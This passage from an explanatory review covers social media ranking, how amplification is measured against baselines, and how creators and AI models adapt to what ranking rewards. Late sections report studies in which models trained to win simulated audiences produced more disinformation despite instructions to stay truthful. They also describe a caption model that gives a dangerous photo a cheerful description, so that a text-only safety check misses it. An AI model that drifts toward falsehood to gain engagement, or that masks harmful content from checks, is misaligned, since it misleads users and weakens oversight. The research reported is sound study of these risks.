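The proof assumes that an item's expected rank improves linearly with its expected popularity, an approximation that simulations support. The assumption about who highlights matters far more. If people at the centre are as ready to highlight as people at the extremes, the result reverses, and raising η to 100 reduces misinformation to 1.7 and polarization to 1.3. Germano and colleagues defend their assumption with an earlier study of over 10 million American Facebook users, in which shares of political and other serious news were concentrated at the two ends of the political spectrum but shares of sport and entertainment were not. If that pattern is general, a high weight on sharing would distort people's views of a vaccine much more than their views of a football club.

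Germano and colleagues also combined the two kinds of loop by giving each side its own ranking. The less weight each ranking gave to the other side's behaviour, the higher engagement and polarization became, while misinformation stayed about the same. To counter a high η, they suggest taxing each highlight, which would lower the platform's most profitable η.

Evidence from a real platform comes from Facebook, which changed its ranking in early 2018 to favour posts that people share and react to, in effect raising η. In surveys from Italy and the United States, people who relied on the internet, and Facebook in particular, for political information became more likely to report extreme positions after the change, relative to people who did not. Their affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other, also increased by comparison.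 These results fit the model, but the comparison is valid only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the change. The same update also made rankings more personalized, so the surveys can't isolate the effect of η.

### Engagement and what people say they want

The loop would be less worrying if people engaged most with the posts they most wanted to see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content*, tested whether they do on Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users through an online platform for paid tasks. A browser extension collected and hid the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking chose for each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about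 every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The table shows how the tweets chosen by the engagement ranking differed from those in the chronological feed. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the answers vary. Social scientists often treat 0.2 as a small difference and 0.5 as a medium one.

| What participants reported | Difference under engagement ranking |
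|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility in political tweets towards the other side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

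Twitter's internal experiments found that people spend more time on the platform with engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. However, Milli and colleagues' participants only slightly preferred the tweets that engagement ranking selected overall, and they liked its political selections less. A platform that measured only time and clicks would count those political tweets as a success.

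Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each reader, using the ten tweets out of about twenty that the reader most wanted to see. It contained less anger and less partisan content than the engagement feed, but most of that reduction came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. So asking people what they want wouldn't necessarily produce a more balanced feed. However, half of the twenty or so tweets came from the engagement ranking, and with more posts to choose from, people might have picked civil ones from the other side.

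The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and reading twenty tweets for a survey isn't the same as scrolling. The researchers also had GPT-4 label the tweets to check the participants' judgements, and got similar results. The engagement feed could include posts from strangers, which the chronological feed left out, so some of the difference may come from the source of the posts.

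In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied only posts from accounts that people followed. In autumn 2024 they recruited 715 American users of X and used a language model to label the posts for 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and protecting nature. They compared each person's ranking of the values with how often the posts expressed them, using a correlation from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). The average correlation was 0.30 for all the posts from followed accounts, and −0.15 for the values that X's ranking favoured among those posts. People had chosen accounts that broadly matched their values, but the ranking tended to promote the posts that matched them less.

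Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible for the mismatch between users' values and the ranking. Participants tended to like and repost posts that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative (−0.07). People may reply to posts they object to, and the ranking, which gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a like, may then show them more such posts. The mismatch was also larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). Epstein and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested this explanation causally. It also rests on little data, because replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement they recorded.

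X has since changed the ranking, and by August 2026 a reply normally had ten times the weight of a like. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a December 2026 thread about the newest code, Mick reports that X now labels posts that push people to reply and that, by X's description, predicted replies "are not counted" in ranking them. The published code doesn't show whether X has switched on this exclusion. The label might catch a post that begs for comments, but a sincere post that angers its opponents could still benefit from their replies.

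### How far does ranking just serve demand?

There is a good case that ranking mostly gives people what they already want. They choose whom to follow, and Epstein and colleagues found that those choices suit their values. Milli and colleagues note that many people once blamed YouTube's recommendations for leading viewers to extreme channels, until later studies found that viewers often arrived through subscriptions and links from other sites. Audits with test accounts try to separate what users seek out from what the platform contributes. Economists also tend to trust what people do more than what they say, since someone may say in a survey that they dislike political quarrels because that seems the right answer, yet read them every evening.

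But what people do under one ranking doesn't reveal what they would choose under another. In Meta's experiment, users engaged more overall when the platform showed them less of something it had been showing them often. The political tweets in Milli and colleagues' study are also hard to explain as a response to demand alone, unless participants systematically misreported what they wanted. Popularity ranking also serves some people's demand to the detriment of others. In Germano and colleagues' model, a person's taste for like-minded news affects nobody else if η, the weight that the ranking gives to highlights, is zero, but once highlights count, the people who share most also determine what the quieter majority sees.

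Researchers have observed some steps of the loop much better than others. X's published code shows how the system turns predictions into a ranking, and platforms openly describe training their models on logged behaviour. The audits of Twitter and X recorded what such rankings selected at a particular moment. The evidence on popularity is harder to interpret. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, found that tweets without a single like got 88% less exposure than they would have had under the baseline. But they counted the likes weeks after the tweets were posted, so a tweet may have had none because the ranking had shown it to few people. To give little-seen posts more exposure, X's August 2026 code can lift one by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place in a feed.

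The slower steps remain mostly theoretical. Bhagat and colleagues assume in their model that tastes drift, and Germano and colleagues derive the crowding out of accurate news from theirs, with indirect support from surveys. Neither of the two audits that compared feeds with people's wishes or values followed the same users long enough to see whether their replies changed their later feeds and whether those feeds then changed the users. Researchers can simulate the whole cycle, but only by assuming how users behave.

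Creators may also learn to write what ranks well, and users tend to follow accounts that the ranking has shown them. Both would also affect the chronological feed that Milli and colleagues used for comparison. If engagement ranking has already made the posts in that feed angrier, the 0.47 standard deviation difference in anger understates the ranking's total effect.

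## Measuring amplification: the ratio and its baseline

When Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking favoured angry tweets, they meant that it showed more of them than a chronological feed would have. Anyone who measures amplification needs a baseline of this kind, an alternative ranking to compare with the actual one. The usual measure is a ratio:

amplification of *x* = impressions of *x* under the ranking / impressions of *x* under the baseline

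Here *x* can be a post, an account, a political party or a type of content. If the ratio is 1, the ranking gives *x* the same exposure as the baseline. Researchers often subtract 1 and report the result as a percentage, so 1.5 becomes 50%.

Suppose a platform has 100,000 users on its usual ranking and 25,000 on a chronological feed. In one week, the first group sees a local newspaper's posts 60,000 times and the second group sees them 10,000 times. That is 0.6 impressions per user in the first group and 0.4 in the second, so the amplification is the ratio of the two, 1.5. The platform could also build both feeds for the same users and count the newspaper's posts in each, regardless of which feed it showed them. Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich describe both methods in *The Myth of "The Algorithm"* (2023), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that defines "the algorithm" as the entire system.

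Some researchers subtract the baseline instead of dividing by it, which can change which account counts as more amplified. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, reused the feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected in February 2023 and counted how many of 376 participants had each account in their feeds. Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter four months earlier, appeared in 94 chronological feeds and 179 engagement-ranked ones. The account hodgetwins appeared in 11 chronological feeds and 50 engagement-ranked ones. Musk's increase was larger than hodgetwins' by subtraction (85 against 39) but smaller by ratio (1.9 against 4.5). Subtraction also works when an account is missing from the baseline, where the ratio would require dividing by zero.

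### What each baseline assumes

*Making Amplification Measurable* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) argues that no baseline is neutral, because nobody can say how many people ought to see a given item. Each of the usual baselines would be neutral only under a condition that real platforms are unlikely to meet.

| Baseline | Condition for neutrality |
|---|---|
| Chronological feed | Users' follows reflect only their own wishes, and accounts that post more often deserve more exposure. |
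| Random order | Every item is equally likely to be a candidate. |
| Most popular first | Popularity owes nothing to earlier rankings. |
| Earlier version of the ranking | The earlier version favoured nobody unduly. |

The chronological feed is the most common baseline, and some legislators seem to regard it as neutral. The Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act, introduced in the US Congress in 2021, aimed to make companies liable if their algorithms amplified misinformation that led to offline violence. It exempted feeds sorted chronologically or by overall popularity.

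A chronological feed gives more space to accounts that post often. In an early version of their paper, Milli and colleagues noted that news outlets were much more dominant in the chronological feed than in the engagement feed, and that the chronological feed was open to spam. If a newspaper posts every ten minutes and the ranking shows each reader only a few of its stories, its ratio may fall below 1 even though nobody set out to suppress the newspaper.

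A chronological feed also leaves out posts from strangers, unless someone the user follows has reposted them. Posts from accounts the user didn't follow made up about 37% of the feeds in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, which covered 463 volunteers. Bouchaud and colleagues concluded that these posts have no neutral baseline, so they measured amplification only among posts from followed accounts. Their baseline was everything those accounts had published during the period studied. Tweets from accounts with fewer than 576 followers got 98% more exposure than their share of that baseline, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% to 183%. Tweets from accounts with more than 110,000 followers got 10% less exposure than their share.

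Whether random order is a fair baseline depends on which posts become candidates. Bower, Lum and colleagues (2022), in *Random Isn't Always Fair*, give an example with ten users and ten creators, A to J. Each user gets a list of four creators and looks only at the first. Ranking by relevance puts each creator first on exactly one list, so everyone gets one impression. However, J is on all ten lists, usually in last place. If the platform shuffles the lists, J has a one in four chance of coming first on each and gets 2.5 impressions on average, while six of the other creators get 0.75. Against this random baseline, the ranking seems to suppress J (1 / 2.5 = 0.4) and amplify the six (1 / 0.75 = 1.33), even though it gives all ten the same exposure. Bower and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, explain that this can happen in practice when a platform fills short lists with popular items.

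A popularity ranking carries over the effects of earlier rankings, since posts that more people saw had more chances to collect likes. It can also show more sensitive content than a personalized ranking. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) compares how often recommenders suggest items with content warnings, such as warnings for blood and gore, with how often such items appear in each user's own history. Recommending the most popular items produced the highest amplification in one dataset, and recommending random items produced the highest in the other. A personalized recommender had the lowest in both. A platform that used popular items as its baseline in the first dataset, or random items in the second, could truthfully report that personalization reduces exposure to sensitive content.

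An earlier version of the ranking suits the narrower purpose of finding out what a particular change did. The platform can run the old and new versions side by side, but outsiders usually can't, even when they have the code. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points in X's 2025 release where the live system depends on models, services, lists or settings that the release doesn't contain.

### Politics on Twitter before its change of owner

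The best-known measurement of amplification comes from inside Twitter. When the company introduced its personalized feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared this group with a random 4% who had the personalized feed. The chronological group included nearly two million daily users.

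The researchers identified 3,634 accounts of national legislators in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Germany. They then measured who saw the legislators' tweets between 1 April and 15 August 2020. They counted people reached rather than impressions. A user counted once a day if at least half of one relevant tweet was visible on their screen for half a second, so someone who saw fifty Conservative tweets counted the same as someone who saw one. Because the personalized group was four times as large, the calculation was essentially

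amplification = (personalized users reached / (4 × chronological users reached) − 1) × 100%

If a party reached 8,000 users in the personalized group and 1,000 in the chronological group, its amplification would be 100%.

Every party had positive amplification, in some cases above 200%. In six of the seven countries, the main right-wing party had higher amplification than the main left-wing party. In Germany, the difference was not statistically significant. The gap was largest in Canada (167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals). In the United Kingdom, amplification was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Parties on the far left and far right generally had lower amplification than moderate ones.

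The result changed when Huszár and colleagues calculated amplification for each politician separately. Some politicians gained as much as 400% and others reached fewer people than they would have on chronological feeds, but amplification was not significantly associated with party.

Both results can be correct because politicians' audiences overlap. In a simple example, two groups of users are the same size, one with chronological feeds and the other with personalized feeds, and two parties have two politicians each. Every politician reaches 100 people on chronological feeds and 200 on personalized ones, so each has an amplification of 100%. Party A's politicians reach the same 100 people on chronological feeds but two separate groups of 200 on personalized ones. The party's reach rises from 100 to 400, an amplification of 300%. Party B's politicians reach separate groups of 100 on chronological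 feeds and the same 200 people on personalized ones, so their party's amplification is zero. The individual figures help show whether a particular politician is at a disadvantage, while the party figures show how many more people hear from the party at all.

Huszár and colleagues also studied tweets linking to American news articles, and the result depended on whose political ratings of the outlets they used. With ratings from the company AllSides, partisan outlets gained more than centrist ones, and the right gained slightly more than the left. With ratings from Ad Fontes Media, the clearest difference was that the most left-wing outlets gained relatively little (10.5%).

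Random assignment didn't isolate the two groups, because people with chronological feeds still saw what people with personalized feeds retweeted. Statisticians call this interference, meaning that one person's treatment affects other people's outcomes. Huszár and colleagues expect that interference made the groups more alike and that their figures therefore understate the true effect. The chronological group also received Twitter's suggestions of accounts to follow, along with personalized search results and notifications.

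These figures describe Twitter in 2020, more than two years before Musk bought it. In the February 2023 data, Efstratiou and colleagues again found that right-leaning accounts gained more exposure from the ranking than left-leaning ones. Government accounts lost exposure compared with unverified accounts, whereas in 2020 politicians' tweets had gained. The advantage of right-leaning accounts disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors, including how many agitating tweets an account posted and whether Musk had replied to it or retweeted it. The advantage can still be real, because a ranking that rewards agitation will help whichever side posts more of it. The result also doesn't prove that Musk's attention caused the gains, since he may have replied to accounts that the ranking was already showing widely.

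Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) later found a similar result in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. They had AI agents run 1,120 test accounts on X in November 2024. X's ranked feed had more toxic, polarizing and right-leaning content than its chronological feed, but not significantly more left-leaning content.

### How a biased past hides amplification

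Users find many of the accounts in their chronological feeds through the platform itself, and Lum and Lazovich built a simulation to show what this does to the ratio. It has 100 accounts, a few of which get an unfair advantage, and each round has three steps:

1. Every account draws a random number from the same bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and posts it. The number stands for the user's interest at that moment, so the most relevant posts for a user are those closest to the user's own number.
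2. The ranking sorts the posts for each user by distance, after subtracting a boost *b* from the distance of every favoured account's post. With a boost of 1, a favoured post at a distance of 1.2 counts as 0.2 and beats an ordinary post at 0.3. The user sees the posts at the top of the list.
3. The user follows each account shown with a probability of 0.05.

Lum and Lazovich ran 50 rounds, then measured amplification over the next five. They divided the number of times the favoured accounts appeared in the ranked feeds by the number of times they appeared in chronological feeds. The accounts were identical apart from the boost, so any extra exposure for the favoured ones came from that boost.

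When the boost was the same throughout, the measured amplification ratio was 1 at every value of *b*, even though the ranking was biased. When the first 50 rounds had no boost, the ratio rose to about 4 for large values of *b*. In another version, the boost was 1 for the first 50 rounds and then changed. For small values of the new boost, the ratio fell below 1, as if the ranking were treating the favoured accounts unfairly. Even for very large values, it was barely above 1.

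A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 20 of the 100 accounts are favoured, and the boost gives them 80% of the places in the ranked feed. Suppose also that users follow a fixed proportion of what they see and that all accounts post equally often. If the ranking was biased in the past, about 80% of the accounts users follow are favoured, and these accounts also fill about 80% of the chronological feed.

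| First 50 rounds | Measurement rounds | Favoured share of ranked feed | Favoured share of chronological feed | Measured amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | Biased | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Biased | Biased | 80% | 80% | 1 |
| Biased | Unbiased | 20% | 80% | 0.25 |

In the last row, the 80 ordinary accounts have 80% of the ranked feed but only 20% of the chronological one, so their measured amplification is 4. A platform that stopped favouring some accounts would therefore seem to have started amplifying all the others fourfold.

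Lum and Lazovich acknowledge that real people don't follow accounts at random and don't all have the same interests. People also follow friends and colleagues they know from elsewhere, so the influence of past ranking on the chronological baseline probably hides only part of the amplification. But an experiment on X found that time spent on the ranked feed did change what people later saw in their chronological feeds.

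The problem affects some studies more than others. Huszár and colleagues' chronological group had never had a personalized home feed, so personalization could influence whom they followed only indirectly, for example through other people's retweets. Milli and colleagues compared two feeds for the same people, most of whom had probably used the ranked feed for years. Their baseline therefore contains more of the ranking's past effects. Morosini and colleagues' agents could follow authors they came across while browsing, so their chronological feeds may also partly reflect what the ranked feed had shown them.

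### Measures without a baseline

Lum and Lazovich doubt that a neutral baseline exists, so they suggest going back to the concerns that made people ask about amplification. If the concern is overtly harmful content, a platform can count how many people see it and how often. A fabricated video with a million impressions is a problem even if a chronological feed would have given it just as many.

If the concern is that some people get too much influence, the platform can measure inequality of exposure with tools economists use for income. The Gini coefficient is the average difference in exposure across all pairs of authors, including each author paired with themselves, divided by twice the average exposure. It is 0 if everyone has the same exposure and close to 1 if one author out of many has all of it. If four authors have 1, 1, 1 and 7 impressions, it is 0.45. The Atkinson index has a setting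 that gives more weight to the authors with the least exposure. The top 1% share is the percentage of impressions that go to the 1% of authors with the most exposure.

*Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics* (Lazovich, Belli and colleagues, 2022) tested these and other measures on more than 100 million authors who tweeted in August 2021. The researchers preferred the top 1% share, partly because non-experts can understand it. In a summary of the study, Lazovich (2022) reports that the top 1% of authors got almost 80% of all impressions. Their share was about 77% for impressions from followed accounts, but close to 99% for some kinds of recommendations from outside the follow network.

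A ranking can amplify tweets from small accounts and still increase inequality, as it did in Bouchaud and colleagues' audit. Among the accounts a user followed, the Gini coefficient rose from 0.72 for the tweets they published to 0.83 for the tweets the user saw. The coefficient also depends on which accounts researchers include. Lazovich and colleagues got values above 0.95 in a population that included authors with no impressions. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) reports an average of just over 0.45 for posts from unfollowed accounts on X, but the lower figure doesn't show that X had become more equal.

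None of these measures depends on who is at the top. Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness*, illustrate this with six people in two groups. Swapping the positions of one person from each group leaves the Gini coefficient at 0.25 but removes the gap between the groups' averages. They also examined likes and retweets for about 175,000 American authors in 2021. On days when overall inequality was higher, the gaps by gender, race and age tended to be larger, but the relationship for political affiliation was weak and not statistically significant. A platform that tracked only overall inequality could therefore miss a shift in exposure from one political side to the other.

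A platform could also reduce inequality by filling feeds with posts that nobody wants to read, so Lum and Lazovich would measure readers' satisfaction as well as inequality. Even then, someone has to decide how much inequality is acceptable. Equal exposure for every author is itself a standard, and a strange one if some post daily and others once a year. Some measures allow for this by comparing exposure with a chosen target, such as exposure in proportion to quality. But *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (2026) points out that different targets can rank the same recommenders differently, so the ranking still depends on the choice of baseline.

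### Comparing rankings without a neutral baseline

A measure of exposure can't show what the ranking causes without a comparison. Suppose users see harmful posts ten million times in a month. If a chronological feed would have shown those posts twelve million times, the ranking reduces the harm. If it would have shown them two million times, the ranking adds eight million impressions. The count alone shows that users face a problem and may justify removing the posts, but a regulator needs to know which case applies before ordering a change to the ranking.

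Lum and Lazovich suggest tracking inequality and satisfaction in A/B tests, so their proposal still addresses the causal question. In such a test, a platform randomly assigns users to two versions of a system and compares the results. One version is the baseline for the other, and neither has to be neutral. In the simplified calculation above, a test that removed the boost for half the users would show the favoured accounts' share of the ranked feed falling from 80% to 20%, a fourfold effect that the comparison with the chronological feed missed.

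On a real platform, the test would probably find less than that. Both groups of users would start with follow networks that the old ranking had helped to form. Many of the candidates come from followed accounts, so favoured accounts would keep part of their advantage after the boost was removed. An A/B test can therefore estimate what a change would do from now on, but not what the feed would look like if the bias had never existed.

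Stray and colleagues propose a standard for reporting amplification. Researchers would state which content they counted, how they identified it, which baseline they used, and what period the result covers. They would count impressions rather than engagement, since users have little control over which posts appear in their feeds. They would also separate the effect of the algorithm from that of user behaviour. Stray and colleagues call the result "relative algorithmic amplification" and recommend comparing more than two algorithms.

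In *Measuring and Understanding Amplification on Social Media Platforms*, Wisniak and Belli (2024) propose that platforms publish "nutrition labels", dashboards that update almost instantly. The labels would list the creators with the most exposure relative to their number of followers, and show how much of a creator's exposure comes from people who don't follow them. They would cover only public figures, to protect privacy. Such labels could quickly reveal that a politician's posts had started reaching far beyond their followers during an election. But follower counts have the same weakness as the chronological feed, because the ranking can change them. An account with 50,000 impressions and 10,000 followers has a ratio of 5. If the ranking then brings it another 40,000 followers and its impressions stay the same, the ratio falls to 1.

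The hardest part of Stray and colleagues' standard is holding user behaviour constant. A platform can do this by building two feeds from the same records on the same day, but the comparison leaves out everything people would do differently under the other ranking. A live experiment includes some of those responses if it lasts long enough, and in some experiments users took three to six months to adapt. Publishers also adapt, responding to the ranking most of their readers get. When Facebook reduced the visibility of sensational posts about health and politics, some publishers started posting more sensational stories about crime.

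## How ranking changes what people and AI models produce

Publishers that switched from health scares to crime stories after Facebook changed its ranking were adapting to what the platform rewarded. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that misinformation research should pay more attention to this kind of adaptation. Most experiments test only whether a ranked feed changes the person who reads it. Clementson describes engagement ranking as a selection environment in which some messages reach more people than others, the people who post learn which ones spread, and the posts available to everyone gradually change.

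The article is a commentary without new data, but a simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 1% of health posts are alarmist, and the ranking gives each of them twice as many impressions as each other post, so *r* is 2. Alarmist posts then get about 2% of the impressions in the first month. If creators always produced each kind of post in proportion to the previous month's impressions, the odds that a post is alarmist would double every month, and 91% of posts would be alarmist after ten months. If only a tenth of posting followed impressions and the rest kept the previous month's mix, the share after ten months would be 2.5%.

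Suppose that, in the faster case, researchers moved some users to a chronological feed after ten months. Alarmist posts would make up 91% of what those users saw, compared with 95% for users who kept the ranked feed. The researchers would measure a gap of four percentage points but miss the rise from 1%, because both feeds draw on the same posts. This is how weak or mixed results on short-term persuasion can coexist with serious risks to the information environment, as Clementson argues. But the two cases differ only in how readily creators adapt, so the argument depends on evidence about that.

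### Do creators follow the rewards?

Stalinski's *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* provides the clearest experimental evidence that feeds affect what people write. A browser extension hid toxic content at random on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks, and users who saw less of it wrote less toxic posts themselves. They also spent less time on the three platforms, saw fewer advertisements and moved to platforms the extension didn't cover. A company that hides toxic content may therefore lose revenue.

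The extension changed what people read, but not how the platforms rewarded their posts. Participants may have copied the tone of what they read, or had fewer insults to answer. The experiment shows that what people read affects what they write, but not that anyone learned which kinds of posts spread.

In *Does User Engagement Shape Congressional Candidates' Issue Agendas on Twitter?*, Ramaswamy and Bailey (2026) found no evidence that candidates learned to tweet more about the issues that got them more engagement. They analysed more than 3.4 million tweets from 1,207 candidates for the US Congress in the 2020 election cycle and 1,275 in the 2022 cycle. Tweets about divisive issues such as guns, abortion and Trump's impeachment got substantially more engagement than tweets about the economy or health care, which mattered more to voters. Yet the candidates mostly tweeted about voters' priorities,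 and even those who gained most from divisive topics were no more likely to discuss them.

Ramaswamy and Bailey found that the extra engagement from divisive topics diminishes, which partly explains the candidates' restraint. In the calculation above, *r* stayed at 2 however common alarmist posts became. If *r* falls as these posts become more common, their growth slows and may stop. Candidates also answer to voters, which may keep them on topics voters care about. The study covers topics rather than tone, so it would miss a candidate who kept tweeting about health care but became angrier about it.

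Michigan Public (2025) reported on a man named Garilao who earns money from AI-generated cat videos. He said his earnings rose sharply in May because he added "Italian brainrot" characters, a group of popular AI-generated figures that includes a shark in Nike trainers. This is his own explanation, and it covers only one month. Ordinary users may adapt much less than people who make videos for money. An experiment that replaced the ranking on Bluesky found no significant change in what users posted.

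### Cheap posts and quick tests

Generative AI makes it much cheaper to find out which content will spread. Suppose one video in 200 becomes a hit and earns $300, while the others earn nothing. If each video costs $40 to make, 200 attempts cost $8,000 and the creator loses $7,700. If each costs ten cents, 200 attempts cost $20 and the creator makes $280. The creator can see from the view counts which video worked, without needing to understand the audience.

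More attempts also make selection stronger. If the appeal of posts follows a bell curve, the most appealing of ten variants is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the most appealing of a hundred is about 2.5 above. Selecting for appeal favours any trait that tends to accompany it. If exaggeration also follows a bell curve and has a correlation of 0.2 with appeal, the most appealing of a hundred variants will on average be half a standard deviation more exaggerated than a typical one, even if the creator never asks for exaggeration.

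*Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) examines how people understand "AI slop", a popular term for careless, low-quality AI-generated content. It notes that TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram fund slop through creator payment programmes while developing their own AI tools for making content. Some of the likes that help slop rank well may come from bots.

A few accounts can reach a very large audience with AI-generated content. 404 Media's *AI Slop of Musk and Trump on TikTok* reports on about two dozen accounts that posted AI-generated audio of Elon Musk and Donald Trump making vaguely motivational statements. Their 400 videos had more than 700 million views in total.

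### Models trained to win an audience

A creator who tests a hundred variants of a post can keep the best one. A developer can also train a model on the best posts, so that all its later posts resemble them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tried this training on two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in simulations of sales, elections and social media.

In the social media task, the model wrote competing posts about a news article. GPT-4o mini simulated twenty readers, each with a different personal description, who commented on the posts and chose the one they preferred. One training method taught the model to produce posts like those that most readers chose. A second method also taught it to predict the readers' comments. The researchers trained on 1,024 articles and tested on another 1,024.

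Both methods made the posts more popular with the simulated readers. With the second method, Qwen's posts won 57.5% of contests against the original model's, and Llama's won 52.4%. GPT-4o then checked the posts for two kinds of harm, and human evaluators validated its checks.

| Harm in social media posts | Original model | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation, Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
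| Disinformation, Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour, Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour, Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

In their abstract, El and Zou report that disinformation on social media rose by 188.6%, but that is the result for Qwen alone. Llama's disinformation fell by 29%. Harm increased in the other nine of the ten combinations of model and harm that they measured across the three simulations, even though they instructed the models to stay truthful. Training for an audience therefore often made these models less safe, but two models are too few to show how general the pattern is.

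Some of the false statements would be hard to spot. A news article reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people, and a trained model's post put the number at 80. An output-level test can catch this error if the evaluator has the article. But a developer who tested only the original Qwen model would report a disinformation rate of 1.66%, and a customer who then trained it on an audience's choices and comments could be using a model with nearly three times that rate.

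El and Zou measured a change in *p* in the exposure formula but didn't measure *r*, because no recommender system distributed the posts. Human judges compared only sales pitches, and they preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%). No one has tested whether people would also prefer the trained models' social media posts.

Other developers have begun to use real audiences. *KARMA* (2026) describes using social media signals such as upvotes and replies to build a reward model, which scores a language model's outputs during training. *From Latent Influence to Language* (2026) describes a system that rewrites a post to suit a chosen audience. Participants in a user study preferred its posts to those of the best competing system, but the reported gains in reach are predictions.

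*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports on a model used on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Its developers improved it over 15 rounds to make its chat characters more engaging, and engagement grew over the nine months after launch. The model also broke its instructions 78% less often, so a more engaging model doesn't have to be worse in every respect. However, a character can follow its instructions and still say false things.

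### Do ranking systems favour machine-written text?

AI-written posts could also get an advantage from the recommender itself, rather than from the audience. Some search systems rank AI-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning, a tendency researchers call source bias. These systems turn queries and passages into embeddings and look for the closest matches, much as a social media platform does when it gathers candidate posts.

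Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrieval systems on 14 datasets in which human-written passages had AI-written counterparts. They compared the human-written and AI-written passages' shares of the top five places, giving higher places more weight. A score of −0.1, for example, means that AI-written passages had 55% of the weighted places and human-written ones 45%.

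Five of the systems had learned from relevance labels, which record which passages answer which queries. All 70 combinations of these systems and datasets favoured AI-written text, although the preference was not statistically significant in nine. The other eight systems gave mixed results. When Huang and colleagues trained three of them on MS MARCO, a large labelled collection of search queries and passages, all three shifted towards AI-written text.

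Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, also found that training on MS MARCO causes the shift toward AI-written passages. They measured how well the retrieval system Contriever put relevant passages first on a dataset of scientific claims. After the training, its score fell from 27.7 to 24.0 for human-written passages and rose from 22.7 to 31.0 for AI-written ones.

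Huang and colleagues trace the bias to the labelled data. Passages that people had marked as relevant were more fluent than other passages and used slightly more specific words. AI-written passages differ from human-written ones in the same two ways, so a system that has learned to use fluency as a proxy for relevance will rank them higher. Balancing these traits in the training examples reduced the bias, as did removing the corresponding component from the embeddings.

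The role of fluency is less certain than that of training. Xion and Nejdl measured how predictable each passage was to the search system and found that predictability agreed with relevance only about as often as chance. Predictability also correlated very weakly with a passage's score in Huang and colleagues' data. Fluency may be only one of several traits involved.

Training on AI-written text also produced a strong preference for it in Xion and Nejdl's tests. As more such text enters the training data, the bias could reinforce itself. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a literature review, cites a study in which the bias did reinforce itself in recommender systems that learned from AI-generated content. Older search systems that match words have no consistent bias toward AI-written text, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval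 Models?* (2025).

Language models can show a similar preference when they choose between texts. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito, Davis and colleagues asked models to choose between descriptions of products and academic papers, and the models mostly favoured descriptions written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 over human ones. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed the data and found that the models shared a preference for AI-written text but had no detectable extra preference for their own. If that holds elsewhere, a platform couldn't remove the bias by using one company's model to judge posts written by another company's model.

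These experiments concern search and pairwise choices rather than social media feeds. On X, a language model can label posts, so such a bias could affect who sees them. But the ranking also depends on predicted likes and replies, and if users dislike AI-written posts, those predictions could cancel the advantage from the bias.

### A generative model inside the recommender

A generative model can also cause harm when it describes someone else's content. Herlihy, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems*, classify the harms that can arise when platforms add such models to recommenders. The researchers work at Pinterest, a platform for sharing and searching images. One harm they identify is "sanitization", in which a model gives a positive description of something dangerous. It could happen like this:

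1. A user uploads a photograph of used syringes lying among litter.
2. The platform asks a model to write a caption, with an instruction to use a positive, uplifting tone where possible.
3. The model writes a cheerful caption about keeping communities clean and leaves out the syringes.
4. A safety check reads the caption but not the photograph, and finds nothing wrong.
5. The recommender system shows the photograph to users.

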